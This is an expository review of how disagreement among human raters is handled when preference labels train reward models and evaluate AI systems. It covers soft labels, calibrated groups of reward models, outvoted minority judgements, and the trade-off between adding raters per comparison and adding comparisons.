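An ordinary reward model would give both cases the same score gap, although the first is nearly a tie and the second is a real conflict. On MultiPref, the new model's AUROC was 0.615, about 0.16 higher than that of the model trained on majority labels, with the same accuracy. On HelpSteer2 it reached 0.582, and a version that predicts the distribution of raters' scores on the five-point scale reached 0.648, with slightly lower accuracy. These are clear improvements, but at an AUROC of 0.615 the model still ranks a diverging and an agreed comparison in the wrong order 38% of the time. It may be good enough to choose which comparisons should get more raters, but it is too unreliable to replace the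 raters.

### One reward model for each point of view

Developers could also train several reward models whose rankings can differ. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls such a group calibrated if the share of reward models that rank response A above response B matches the share of raters who prefer A. For example, if three of four raters choose A, three of four equally weighted reward models should rank A higher.

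The method starts by fitting one reward model to the soft labels. It then measures how much the reward models' votes differ from the raters' votes on each comparison, trains the next reward model on those errors, and adjusts all the weights. It needs no rater identities, but many different mixtures of opinion can produce the same vote shares, so the reward models needn't correspond to real groups of people.

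The researchers trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets and compared them with the best possible single model that always votes for one response. When 75% of raters prefer A, that single model votes 100% for A, so its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625. Groups of two to four reward models had a lower average error than that single model on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

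This benchmark can be easy to beat, even with a pair of reward models whose scores are exactly opposite. Such a pair always splits 50–50, so it predicts nothing about the raters. If m is the average share of raters on the majority side, the pair's average error is lower than the benchmark by 0.75 − m. In MultiPref, m is 0.63, so the pair's error would be 0.12 below the benchmark. It would also be slightly below the benchmark on HelpSteer2, where m is 0.74, and slightly above it on PersonalLLM, whose "raters" are themselves reward models. The strongest evidence comes from a set of Reddit summaries with an m of 0.84, where the opposite-score pair's error would be 0.09 above the benchmark but the trained group still beat the benchmark.

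The comparison also leaves out an ordinary reward model that outputs a probability. When 75% of raters choose A, a single model trained on soft labels can in principle predict 0.75. The results in *Diverging Preferences* suggest that single models do this poorly in practice, but the two papers use different measures, and a direct comparison would be more convincing. Neither paper used its new reward models to train a language model, so it is still unclear whether better predictions of disagreement lead to responses that people prefer. Both papers rely on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, as RGPO does, so their findings agree partly because they share raters and prompts.

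### Learning how strong a preference is

A soft label sets a target for the gap between two responses' scores. *ResponseRank* assumes less and uses only the order of the gaps. It ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, using any sign of strength, such as a quick answer or high agreement among raters. Because some people always answer quickly, it can rank each rater's comparisons separately. The reward model then learns to score the preferred response higher in every comparison, with larger gaps for stronger preferences.

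For a strong preference with gap s₁ and a weaker one with gap s₂, the loss is

loss = −log[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] − log[e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the loss is 0.72. If the model swaps the two gaps, so that s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the loss rises to 1.53, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases. With only one comparison to rank, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can also include comparisons that have no information about preference strength.

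In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the improvement came from the information in them. But the simulation was designed so that stronger preferences led to faster choices, and real response times are more ambiguous.

The researchers also report better data efficiency in a language-model test that used agreement among raters to measure the strength of a preference. A developer who knows how far raters agree already has several votes per comparison, so the obvious alternative is soft-label training on all of them. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of strength. If two equally large groups of raters strongly prefer opposite responses, agreement is as low as it would be if every rater were indifferent, and the method would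 rank the comparison among the weakest.

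## Whose judgements a combined label leaves out

Suppose raters often choose between a brief answer and a detailed one. Each time, 60% prefer the brief answer and 40% prefer the detailed one, and neither group is mistaken.

The larger the panel, the more often majority voting labels the brief answer as better. The detailed answer wins 40% of the labels with one rater per comparison, 35% with three, 27% with nine and 2% with 101. Adding raters makes the combined label more reliable, but it also removes more of the smaller group's preference. A soft label of 0.6 for the brief answer preserves that preference.

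A reliability model may score the smaller group as inaccurate, as in the earlier example of two groups with different preferences. It then gives that group's votes less weight on every comparison, including those where the groups agree. If the groups differ on only a fifth of the dataset and every rater makes a mistake 10% of the time, the smaller group's estimated accuracy is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its votes count about half as much as the larger group's.

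Even a soft label doesn't guarantee that the trained model keeps the 40%. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the model that training aims at:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀ is the initial model and β controls how closely training keeps to it. If the initial model gives both answers equally often, the trained one gives the brief answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. With no penalty for leaving the initial model, it always gives the brief answer. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, call this limit "preference collapse".

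It isn't obvious that a model should answer in the same proportions as the votes. If 60% of users prefer brief answers, giving brief answers to a random 60% of users matches the preferences of only 52%, whereas always answering briefly matches 60%. But then the other 40% never get the answers they prefer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much they lose, which votes don't measure.

### What one reward model learns from people who differ

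Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from pooled votes. They assume unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs of responses and a model that can give each response any score. The model then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a random rater prefers a response to the alternatives. If a prompt has only two responses, the one with more votes wins. With three or more, merging the votes before training can change the order:

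| Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | A | B | C |
| 39% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

Suppose 51% of raters prefer response A to both B and C, and the other 49% like A least. Majority labels rank A first. Training on every individual vote ranks B first, because B wins 49% of its votes against A and 90% against C. No rater puts B last, so in this case individual votes lead to a compromise that majority labels miss.

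Pooling votes can still produce a result that goes against a minority's strong need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by twenty units each. Including it would benefit users by 3.2 units on average, but they would vote 80 to 20 against it.

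Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also prove that pooled votes do rank responses by average benefit if people's tastes vary in the same random way for every response. The problem arises when a particular kind of response, such as one about grants, matters a great deal to a few people. Still, they don't think strong preferences should always win, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

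An outvoted view can also come from raters who were given different instructions. In HH-RLHF, some raters judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on the whole dataset has no input showing which question each label answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. It scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. They then trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of that spread. This reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on the helpfulness labels fell from 68% to 66%. The method in effect lets the more critical judgements override the others, which is more suitable for safety than for a disagreement about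 length.

Shirali and colleagues see the tendency to compromise as a flaw. In their example, one group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average score, but medium ones narrowly have the highest Borda count, winning 50.3% of their comparisons. At β = 0.1, DPO would produce a medium summary only about 14% more often than a short one. Training on the average score would make a short summary 28 times as likely as a medium one.

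The average score is also a debatable target. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between a person's scores for two summaries measures only how consistently they choose one over the other. Someone who "strongly favours" the long summary here picks it over the short one 98% of the time, but they might not care much which they get. Averaging these scores gives the most weight to the most consistent people, which has the same drawbacks as weighting raters by self-consistency.

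A Borda count also depends on which other responses the developer collected. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which two groups favour different responses. When the share of a third response in the data rises from 2% to 4%, the top two swap places, even with unlimited data. They also tested 1,519 Pew survey questions, treating the answer options as responses. A different mix of options could change the ranking in only 20% of the questions and the winner in only 9%.

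### Why anonymous votes aren't enough

Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous labels can't reveal how widely preferences are spread. The proof covers any method that fits a model by minimizing an average loss, which includes most methods in use. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe exactly what remains unknown. Three very different populations could produce the 60–40 split:

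| Population | Picks the brief answer | Same person picks it twice | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, leaning towards brief | 60% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% firmly prefer brief, 40% detailed | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 20% prefer brief, the rest don't care | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Collecting more anonymous votes would only make the estimate of 60% more precise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of Arabic sexism labels, cites earlier evidence that disagreement persists as ratings accumulate. The split would also persist in all three populations above, so persistence alone doesn't show that people hold different views.

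Having the same person label a comparison twice separates firm preferences from wavering ones. A "no preference" option identifies people who don't care either way. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both to tell all the possibilities apart.

Their simulations used 512 anonymous labels per comparison, far more than any preference dataset has. Shirali and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer labels per comparison. They train a model on pairs of labels from the same person, which can be about different comparisons, and use it to predict how that person would answer one comparison twice. A dataset with rater identities already contains such pairs. The estimate depends on how well the model generalizes, and it gives only the spread of preferences, which is enough for an approximate correction to DPO but not for the exact average score.

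Shirali and colleagues' method can learn the exact average, but it needs a label from every group on every comparison, and it trains only on the comparisons where all the groups agree. Those comparisons still reflect how the groups differ. Suppose one group picks A 90% of the time and another 40%. Both pick A with probability 0.36 and both pick B with probability 0.06, so agreements favour A by 6 to 1. The logarithm of 6, about 1.79, is exactly the sum of the two groups' score gaps. Keeping only the unanimous labels from an ordinary panel doesn't have this property, because a random panel often has nobody from the smaller group.

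The method was tested on HH-RLHF comparisons with three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the average score rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the simulated votes on each comparison were redrawn until all three groups agreed, so no comparisons were lost to disagreement. Real raters who hold firm and opposite views might never agree, however many times they voted.

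### Differences between demographic groups

These results show what could go wrong if people differ, but not how much real groups differ. In addition to the experiment on merging rules described in the previous section, Ali and colleagues compared how different groups rated the same responses about gender. Their regression accounts for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
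|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% lower for toxicity, 21% lower for stereotypes |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27% higher for emotional awareness |
| Black participants | White participants | 44% higher for emotional awareness |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | 41% lower for helpfulness |

This type of regression models the odds of a higher rating, so the percentages probably describe odds. If so, the changes in probability are smaller than the percentages suggest. For example, 44% higher odds would raise a 50% chance to 59%, and 18% lower odds would reduce it to 45%.

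Ali and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and scored them with GPT-4o-mini, as before. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. So the choice of raters changed the model, but by less than the 0.084 gap between majority voting and keeping every rating.

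Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses, yet models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Stricter raters' labels may improve a model more. Women were stricter about toxicity, liberals and White participants about emotional awareness, and in each case the stricter group's ratings produced the larger improvement. Alternatively, the groups may mean different things by emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may better reflect what liberals and White participants mean by it. In that case, a low score wouldn't show that a model serves conservative or Black users badly. To find out, researchers would have to ask each group to rate the trained models.

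### Safety judgements that the majority overrules

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for specific judgements that a majority label leaves out. They used DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. They fitted simple rules to each demographic group's majority labels. A rule marks a conversation as unsafe if it contains a particular combination of features, such as a false claim by the user and a kind reply that changes the subject. They then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority labels of all raters together.

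Most groups had their own rules that flagged conversations the overall majority called safe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly and moved on. Millennials tended to call the conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The groups whose rules captured the least of their disagreement with the majority were the largest in their categories, such as women and White raters.

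Some of this pattern would appear even if the groups had identical views. Larger groups contribute more of the votes that decide the overall majority, so they differ from it less. Smaller groups' majorities also vary more by chance. If 45% of all raters call a conversation unsafe, a random group of 25 will have a majority for "unsafe" about 31% of the time, and a random group of 60 about 18%. Comparing the real groups with random groups of the same size would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in the groups' views.

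Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group objects. But these rules can only mark conversations as unsafe, so a group that finds the majority overcautious can't express this, and each added group makes the system stricter.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". That is moderately higher than the roughly 33% expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters draw the line between hate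 speech and offensive posts in different places.

Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether the dissenters had misread the posts. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and pairs who disagreed about hate speech highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed. This is evidence that both raters had read the post, though even a careless reader would notice an obvious slur. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate differences in values from noise, because a two-to-one split could be one person's mistake. The dataset also has no information about who the raters were.

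Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers, one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one on each rater's labels separately. All three were right on 80–83% of the undisputed posts but only 55–58% of the disputed ones. They argue that changes to training therefore can't restore what the majority vote removed. The test doesn't support this, because they appear to have scored the classifiers against the majority label. A classifier that learned the minority's view perfectly would then be marked wrong every time it expressed that view. The classifiers' confidence when they were wrong about disputed hate-or-offensive posts is a fairer sign of what soft labels do. It fell from 0.71 with majority labels to 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate raters. None of this involved RLHF, and Muhumuza and colleagues present the link to reward models as a hypothesis.

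### Acceptable answers that lose

A combined label can also hide that people would have accepted the losing response. A chatbot asked about Malaysia's independence could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the small Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, described earlier, a second response also had majority support on 79% of prompts, about what random acceptance would give. All three participants accepted two or more responses on 21.5% of prompts, also close to the roughly 18% expected by chance.

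Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner distorts which responses look popular. Each prompt had three responses. Response A won most often, on 57 prompts against 36 for B, although participants accepted B slightly more often overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and if ties went to the response listed first, that rule may explain most of A's lead. The safer conclusion is that a forced choice doesn't show whether people rejected a losing response or liked it almost as much as the winner.

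Splitting the judgement into separate criteria doesn't remove the problem. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* with MultiPref, whose raters compared responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. Under their rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They applied the rule to 2,707 judgements, first using the rater's own criterion scores and then using the average scores of the other three raters. The result contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases using the rater's own scores and in 28.8% using the others' average.

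Averaging didn't cause the gap, because using one other rater's scores produced a similar one. The raters disagreed about how helpful or truthful each response was, not just about which quality mattered more. The 0.6% may overstate how well raters' own scores explain their choices, since someone who has already picked a winner may fill in the criteria to match. Still, if a developer averages each criterion across raters, more than a quarter of the individual judgements contradict the result, even where the averaged criteria all favour the same response.

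### When dissent should lose

Some dissent is simply a mistake. DICES includes labels from safety experts, and Oesterling and colleagues compared each rater's rules with the experts'. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful. Their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, so outvoting them loses nothing. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request. The experts called such replies safe, but the guidelines hadn't covered the case, and Oesterling and colleagues think the objection has merit. A combined label would hide both kinds of dissent, although raters need better training to fix the first and clearer guidelines to fix the second.

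Guidelines may also rightly override raters' tastes. If raters are judging on the designers' behalf, or providing evidence about a fact, the label need not give any weight to a preference for confident but invented medical advice, even if 40% of raters hold it.

People within the same demographic group also often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among White participants, 0.44 among Black participants and 0.38 among both men and women. A separate majority label for each group would therefore still leave out many people's judgements. Some of the disagreement within groups will be noise, but these ratings can't show how much, because nobody rated the same response twice.

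Modelling each rater separately avoids combining their labels, but it works least well for the people whose judgements a combined label leaves out. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested 15 such methods on 46 datasets and found that they were less accurate for raters who agreed less with others. Having more labels from a rater made no significant difference to accuracy. Some of these raters may have been careless and had no consistent view to learn, since random answers are also impossible to predict.

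*NUTMEG* (2025) uses a Bayesian model that estimates each rater's competence but allows different groups to have different right answers. In the 60–40 example, the model could estimate an accuracy of 0.9 for both groups and keep two labels, one for people who want brief answers and one for people who want detail. This works only if the groups in the model match the way raters disagree. If the developer sorts raters by gender, and men and women are equally likely to want detail, the model gives both groups the label "brief" and again estimates low accuracy for the 40% who want detail.

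## More raters per comparison or more comparisons

Every extra rater on a comparison uses a label that could have gone to a new comparison. A budget of 12,000 labels covers 12,000 comparisons with one rater each, or 4,000 with three. Three raters give a more accurate majority label, but the reward model is then trained on a third as many comparisons.

### The error in an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. Each label counts as 1 if the rater prefers the new model and 0 otherwise, and the average is the new model's win rate. With N comparisons and K raters for each, chance affects the average in two ways. The new model does better on some comparisons than on others, with variance I (the item variance). Labels also differ between raters on the same comparison, with variance R (the rater variance). Averaging K labels reduces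 the rater variance on one comparison to R/K, and averaging over N comparisons divides everything by N:

variance of the average = (I + R/K) / N = I/N + R/(NK).

If the budget is B = NK labels, this equals (K·I + R) / B. Rater variance has the same effect however the developer divides the budget, but the effect of item variance grows with K. One rater per comparison is therefore best even if raters are very noisy, although more noise reduces its relative advantage.

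If the win rate is near 50%, a single label has a variance of 0.25. If two raters disagree on 32% of comparisons, the rater variance is half that rate, 0.16, which leaves 0.09 for the item variance. With 12,000 comparisons rated once, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25 / 12,000), or 0.46 percentage points. With 4,000 comparisons rated three times, it is √(0.43 / 12,000), or 0.60 points. The three-rater design would need about 20,600 labels to match the single-rater design's standard error.

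This assumes that labels are the only cost. If a new comparison costs c times as much as a label, for example because an expert has to write the prompt, the best K is about √(c·R/I). In this example, three raters per comparison become best when c is about 5. Neither adding raters nor adding comparisons removes a bias that all the raters share.

### Training on more comparisons

A reward model also pools evidence from many comparisons, so we might expect the same result in training. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested these two ways of using 12,000 labels. They used four language tasks whose datasets have several labels per example, and trained up to three models on each. The table gives average scores. The "gold" column uses all 12,000 examples with the datasets' final labels, many of which merge three to five votes. The last column shows results for an adaptive design,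 described below.

| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times, majority | 12,000 gold labels | 10,000 labelled once, 1,000 of them rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting offensive posts | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Finding answers in news stories | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 | 29.2 |

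Single labels beat majority labels in all eleven pairings of task and model, although on the last two tasks scores varied between training runs by about as much as the gap between the two designs, or more. The gold column helps explain the result. Better labels on the same 12,000 examples raised scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, while having 4,000 merged labels instead of 12,000 lowered scores by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

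Some of the loss may come from the merging rule. When three raters choosing among four kinds of sentiment all disagreed, Chen and colleagues picked one of their labels at random. Keeping all three votes might have worked better, as it did in the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues. None of the tasks involved preferences between responses, and the models were small. The finding may also not carry over to very careless raters, because Khetan and Oh (2016), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that collecting one label per example works better only when raters are accurate enough.

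Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test on preferences in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained language models to predict what share of a population would prefer each response. One dataset had 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, and the other had 50,000 comparisons with one label each. The error below is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the share in ten new labels.

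| Training method | Data | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the average label | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues conclude that many single labels are more efficient, and attribute this to the greater variety of prompts. The experiment can't establish this, because the training method changed along with the data. For Qwen, switching between the two rewards changed the error by 0.030 on identical data, more than the 0.025 gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the better reward. With the logarithmic reward, the single labels did worse than both versions of fine-tuning. Applying the squared-error reward to both datasets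 would separate the two effects. In addition, the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, which may vary less than people do, or in different ways.

Adding more comparisons doesn't help if they are poor. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated comparisons to their initial set and gained almost nothing. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the full mixture, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The curation used human checks and automatic filtering, not panels of raters, so the result doesn't favour three votes per comparison over one.

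### More people, or more labels from each

A developer who has settled on one rater per comparison still has to decide how many people to hire. Twelve people could give 1,000 labels each, or 12,000 people one each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. For a large budget B, the main term of their limit is

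√(2g · (W + n·V) / B),

where n is the number of labels per rater, W is how much the error varies within one rater's labels, V is how much raters' average errors differ, and g depends on the confidence required. This has the same form as the variance above, with raters in place of comparisons. It is smallest at n = 1, a newly drawn rater for every example.

Even small differences between people matter if each person gives many labels. If V is only 5% of the total variance and each rater gives 100 labels, W + n·V is 5.95 times as large as with one label each. By this measure, 12,000 labels from 120 people are worth about 2,000 from separate people. Having three of the same 120 people label each comparison wouldn't help, because the total number of raters would stay the same.

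The formula is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error needn't follow it exactly. But Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, and found that predictions for new users improved with the number of raters.

However, hiring a new person for every label makes it impossible to estimate any rater's reliability or tastes. In most of their tests, Barreto and colleagues themselves used 10 to 50 labels from a new user to adapt the reward model to that person. To test smaller budgets, *ResponseRank* builds smaller training sets by adding all of one rater's comparisons at a time, because choosing comparisons at random could leave some raters with only one or two.

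### Ranking models and measuring disagreement

Developers also use human labels to evaluate finished models, and the evidence here at first seems contradictory. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied rankings of translation systems. Three professional translators had marked the errors in every system's version of 181 documents. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study reproduced every significant difference found in the first. Rating n documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice.

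Riley and colleagues write that the choice depends on whether documents or raters add more noise. But for average scores, the variance formula implies that one rating per document is at least as good in either case. They had at most three ratings per document, all from experts, and they warn that other evaluations may differ.

Other evaluations do point towards far more raters, because they measure something else. Suppose that on every item 70% of people would call a response safe. Model A correctly predicts 70%, while model B predicts 90%. The developer compares each prediction with the share of raters who actually said "safe" and averages the absolute differences:

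| Raters per item | Average error, model A | Average error, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.20 |

With one rater per item, the observed share is always 0 or 1, and the overconfident model looks better. Adding items only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Rater noise doesn't cancel out across items as it would in an average score, because the developer takes the absolute difference on each item before averaging. Squared error ranks the models correctly even with one rater per item, giving A 0.21 and B 0.25, so a developer who uses it can still spend the budget on new items. The same property lets a model trained with the squared-error reward in Li and colleagues' experiment learn shares from single labels.

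*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studied this choice with simulations fitted to real datasets. One simulated model answered exactly as the human population did, and the other was slightly distorted. The researchers checked how easily they could identify the better model with a statistical test. When they scored the models by absolute error, they got the most from a fixed budget by using many raters per item, in some cases as many as 100. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters, because small changes in an item's score often don't change which model is closer.

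Pandita, Korn and colleagues extended the method to categorical labels in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). For each of five datasets, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. They trace the usual three to five raters per item to research on training data, which had a different purpose. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty, present the method as a guide for benchmark builders in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026).

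Those simulations treated every label as coming from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real labels instead, and for two datasets accounted for the same people rating many items. The table shows the smallest budget they tried at which they could detect a model with 30% of its answers scrambled, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. "Accuracy" compares majority labels, and "absolute error" compares each label's share.

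| Dataset | Measure | Budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | Accuracy | 5,000 | 40 |
| | Absolute error | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stanford toxicity (social media comments) | Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 |
| | Absolute error | 1,000 | 20 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries; repeat raters ignored) | Accuracy | 10,000 | 100 |
| | Absolute error | 1,000 | 100 |

Ignoring repeat raters made the tests look more powerful than they were. For accuracy on the toxicity data, the required budget appeared to be 500 instead of 2,500.

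The exact numbers of raters are less reliable than the general pattern. The toxicity dataset has about five labels per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 contains the same answers several times. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of DICES's 123 raters, the results resembled those for toxicity, which suggests that the low figures partly reflect the small number of labels per item. The method of counting wins, which favoured more items in Homan and colleagues' study, did best on both DICES and D3code with 100 raters, the largest panel Pandita and colleagues tried.

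All three simulation studies also gave each model as many answers per item as there were human raters. Raising K, the number of raters per item, therefore improved the estimates of both the model's behaviour and human opinion. Extra model answers are cheap, so a developer could collect 100 per item alongside ten human labels. The studies didn't test this, so they may overstate how many human raters are needed.

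The studies seem to conflict mostly because they use labels for different purposes. A reward model and a ranking by average score both pool evidence across items, so new items help them more than extra labels on the same items. Measuring how opinion splits on each item requires several raters per item, unless the measure can average out the noise in single labels.

### Extra labels only where they are needed

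Developers can vary the number of raters per comparison. The simplest adaptive rule is to collect two labels and ask a third rater only if the first two disagree. The result is always the same as a three-rater majority, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If the first two raters disagree on 32% of comparisons, the rule uses an average of 2.32 labels per comparison instead of three, so 12,000 labels cover about 5,170 comparisons instead of 4,000.

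Stopping after two raters if they agree saves labels for majority voting but distorts soft labels, because some of the third raters would have disagreed. If each rater picks the better response 80% of the time, the average recorded share for that response is 83%.

Researchers can also use a trained model to choose which labels to recheck. In their adaptive design, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 single labels, collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 it fitted worst, took the majority and trained again. This beat single labels on all four tasks, though only by 0.1 to 0.7 points on average. The choice of labels to recheck mattered more. With one of the models, rechecking 1,000 random examples scored 0.5 to 1.4 points below labelling 12,000 examples once. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels that the method selected differed from the gold label.

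For preference data, rechecking surprising labels could entrench a majority view. Suppose again that 60% of raters firmly prefer brief answers and 40% detailed ones, and that the model has learned to predict "brief". If the developer has two more raters recheck every "detailed" label but no "brief" ones, they will overturn a "detailed" label 36% of the time. The share of "detailed" labels falls from 40% to 26%, lower than the 35% that an ordinary three-rater majority would leave. Labels that follow a widely shared bias would also go unchecked, because they match the model's predictions.

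Other adaptive methods choose which comparisons to label. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its method of choosing pairs produced more informative data than random pairs when the budget was tight, but it doesn't test extra raters per pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that also choose the rater, using a number β that measures how closely each rater's choices follow the reward scores.

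If a rater prefers A with probability p = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where r is a response's score and β is the rater's precision, one label carries information β²p(1 − p) about the score gap. On an evenly matched pair, a rater with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. On a pair with a gap of 3, the more precise rater provides less than a quarter as much, because that rater's answer is almost certain in advance. Sending the more precise raters to easy comparisons would therefore be wasteful.

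These methods tend to select close comparisons, including some that are close because people are divided. They may then keep collecting labels for comparisons that more labels can't settle.

### What overlap makes it possible to measure

Even if single labels train a better reward model, the developer can't diagnose the model's errors unless some comparisons have labels from several raters. Suppose the model predicts only 70% of held-out labels. The raters may have been careless, they may have had different tastes, or the model may have learned poorly. With only one label per comparison, these causes are hard to tell apart. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues cite reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets.

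Measuring agreement takes only a small share of the labels. To estimate a disagreement rate of 32% to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs second labels on about 930 comparisons. The rest of the 12,000 labels can cover 11,070 different comparisons, 8% fewer than if none were labeled twice. The developer should choose the 930 at random, because a sample of doubtful comparisons would overstate disagreement.

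Identifying which raters make mistakes takes more planning, because methods like Dawid–Skene need rater identities and enough comparisons labeled by several raters. The developer should also set aside part of the labeling budget for repeat ratings.

Measuring how people divide on a single comparison takes many more raters. Even 60 votes out of 100 are barely distinguishable from an even split. Large panels therefore make most sense for a small set of questions where the division itself matters, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request.
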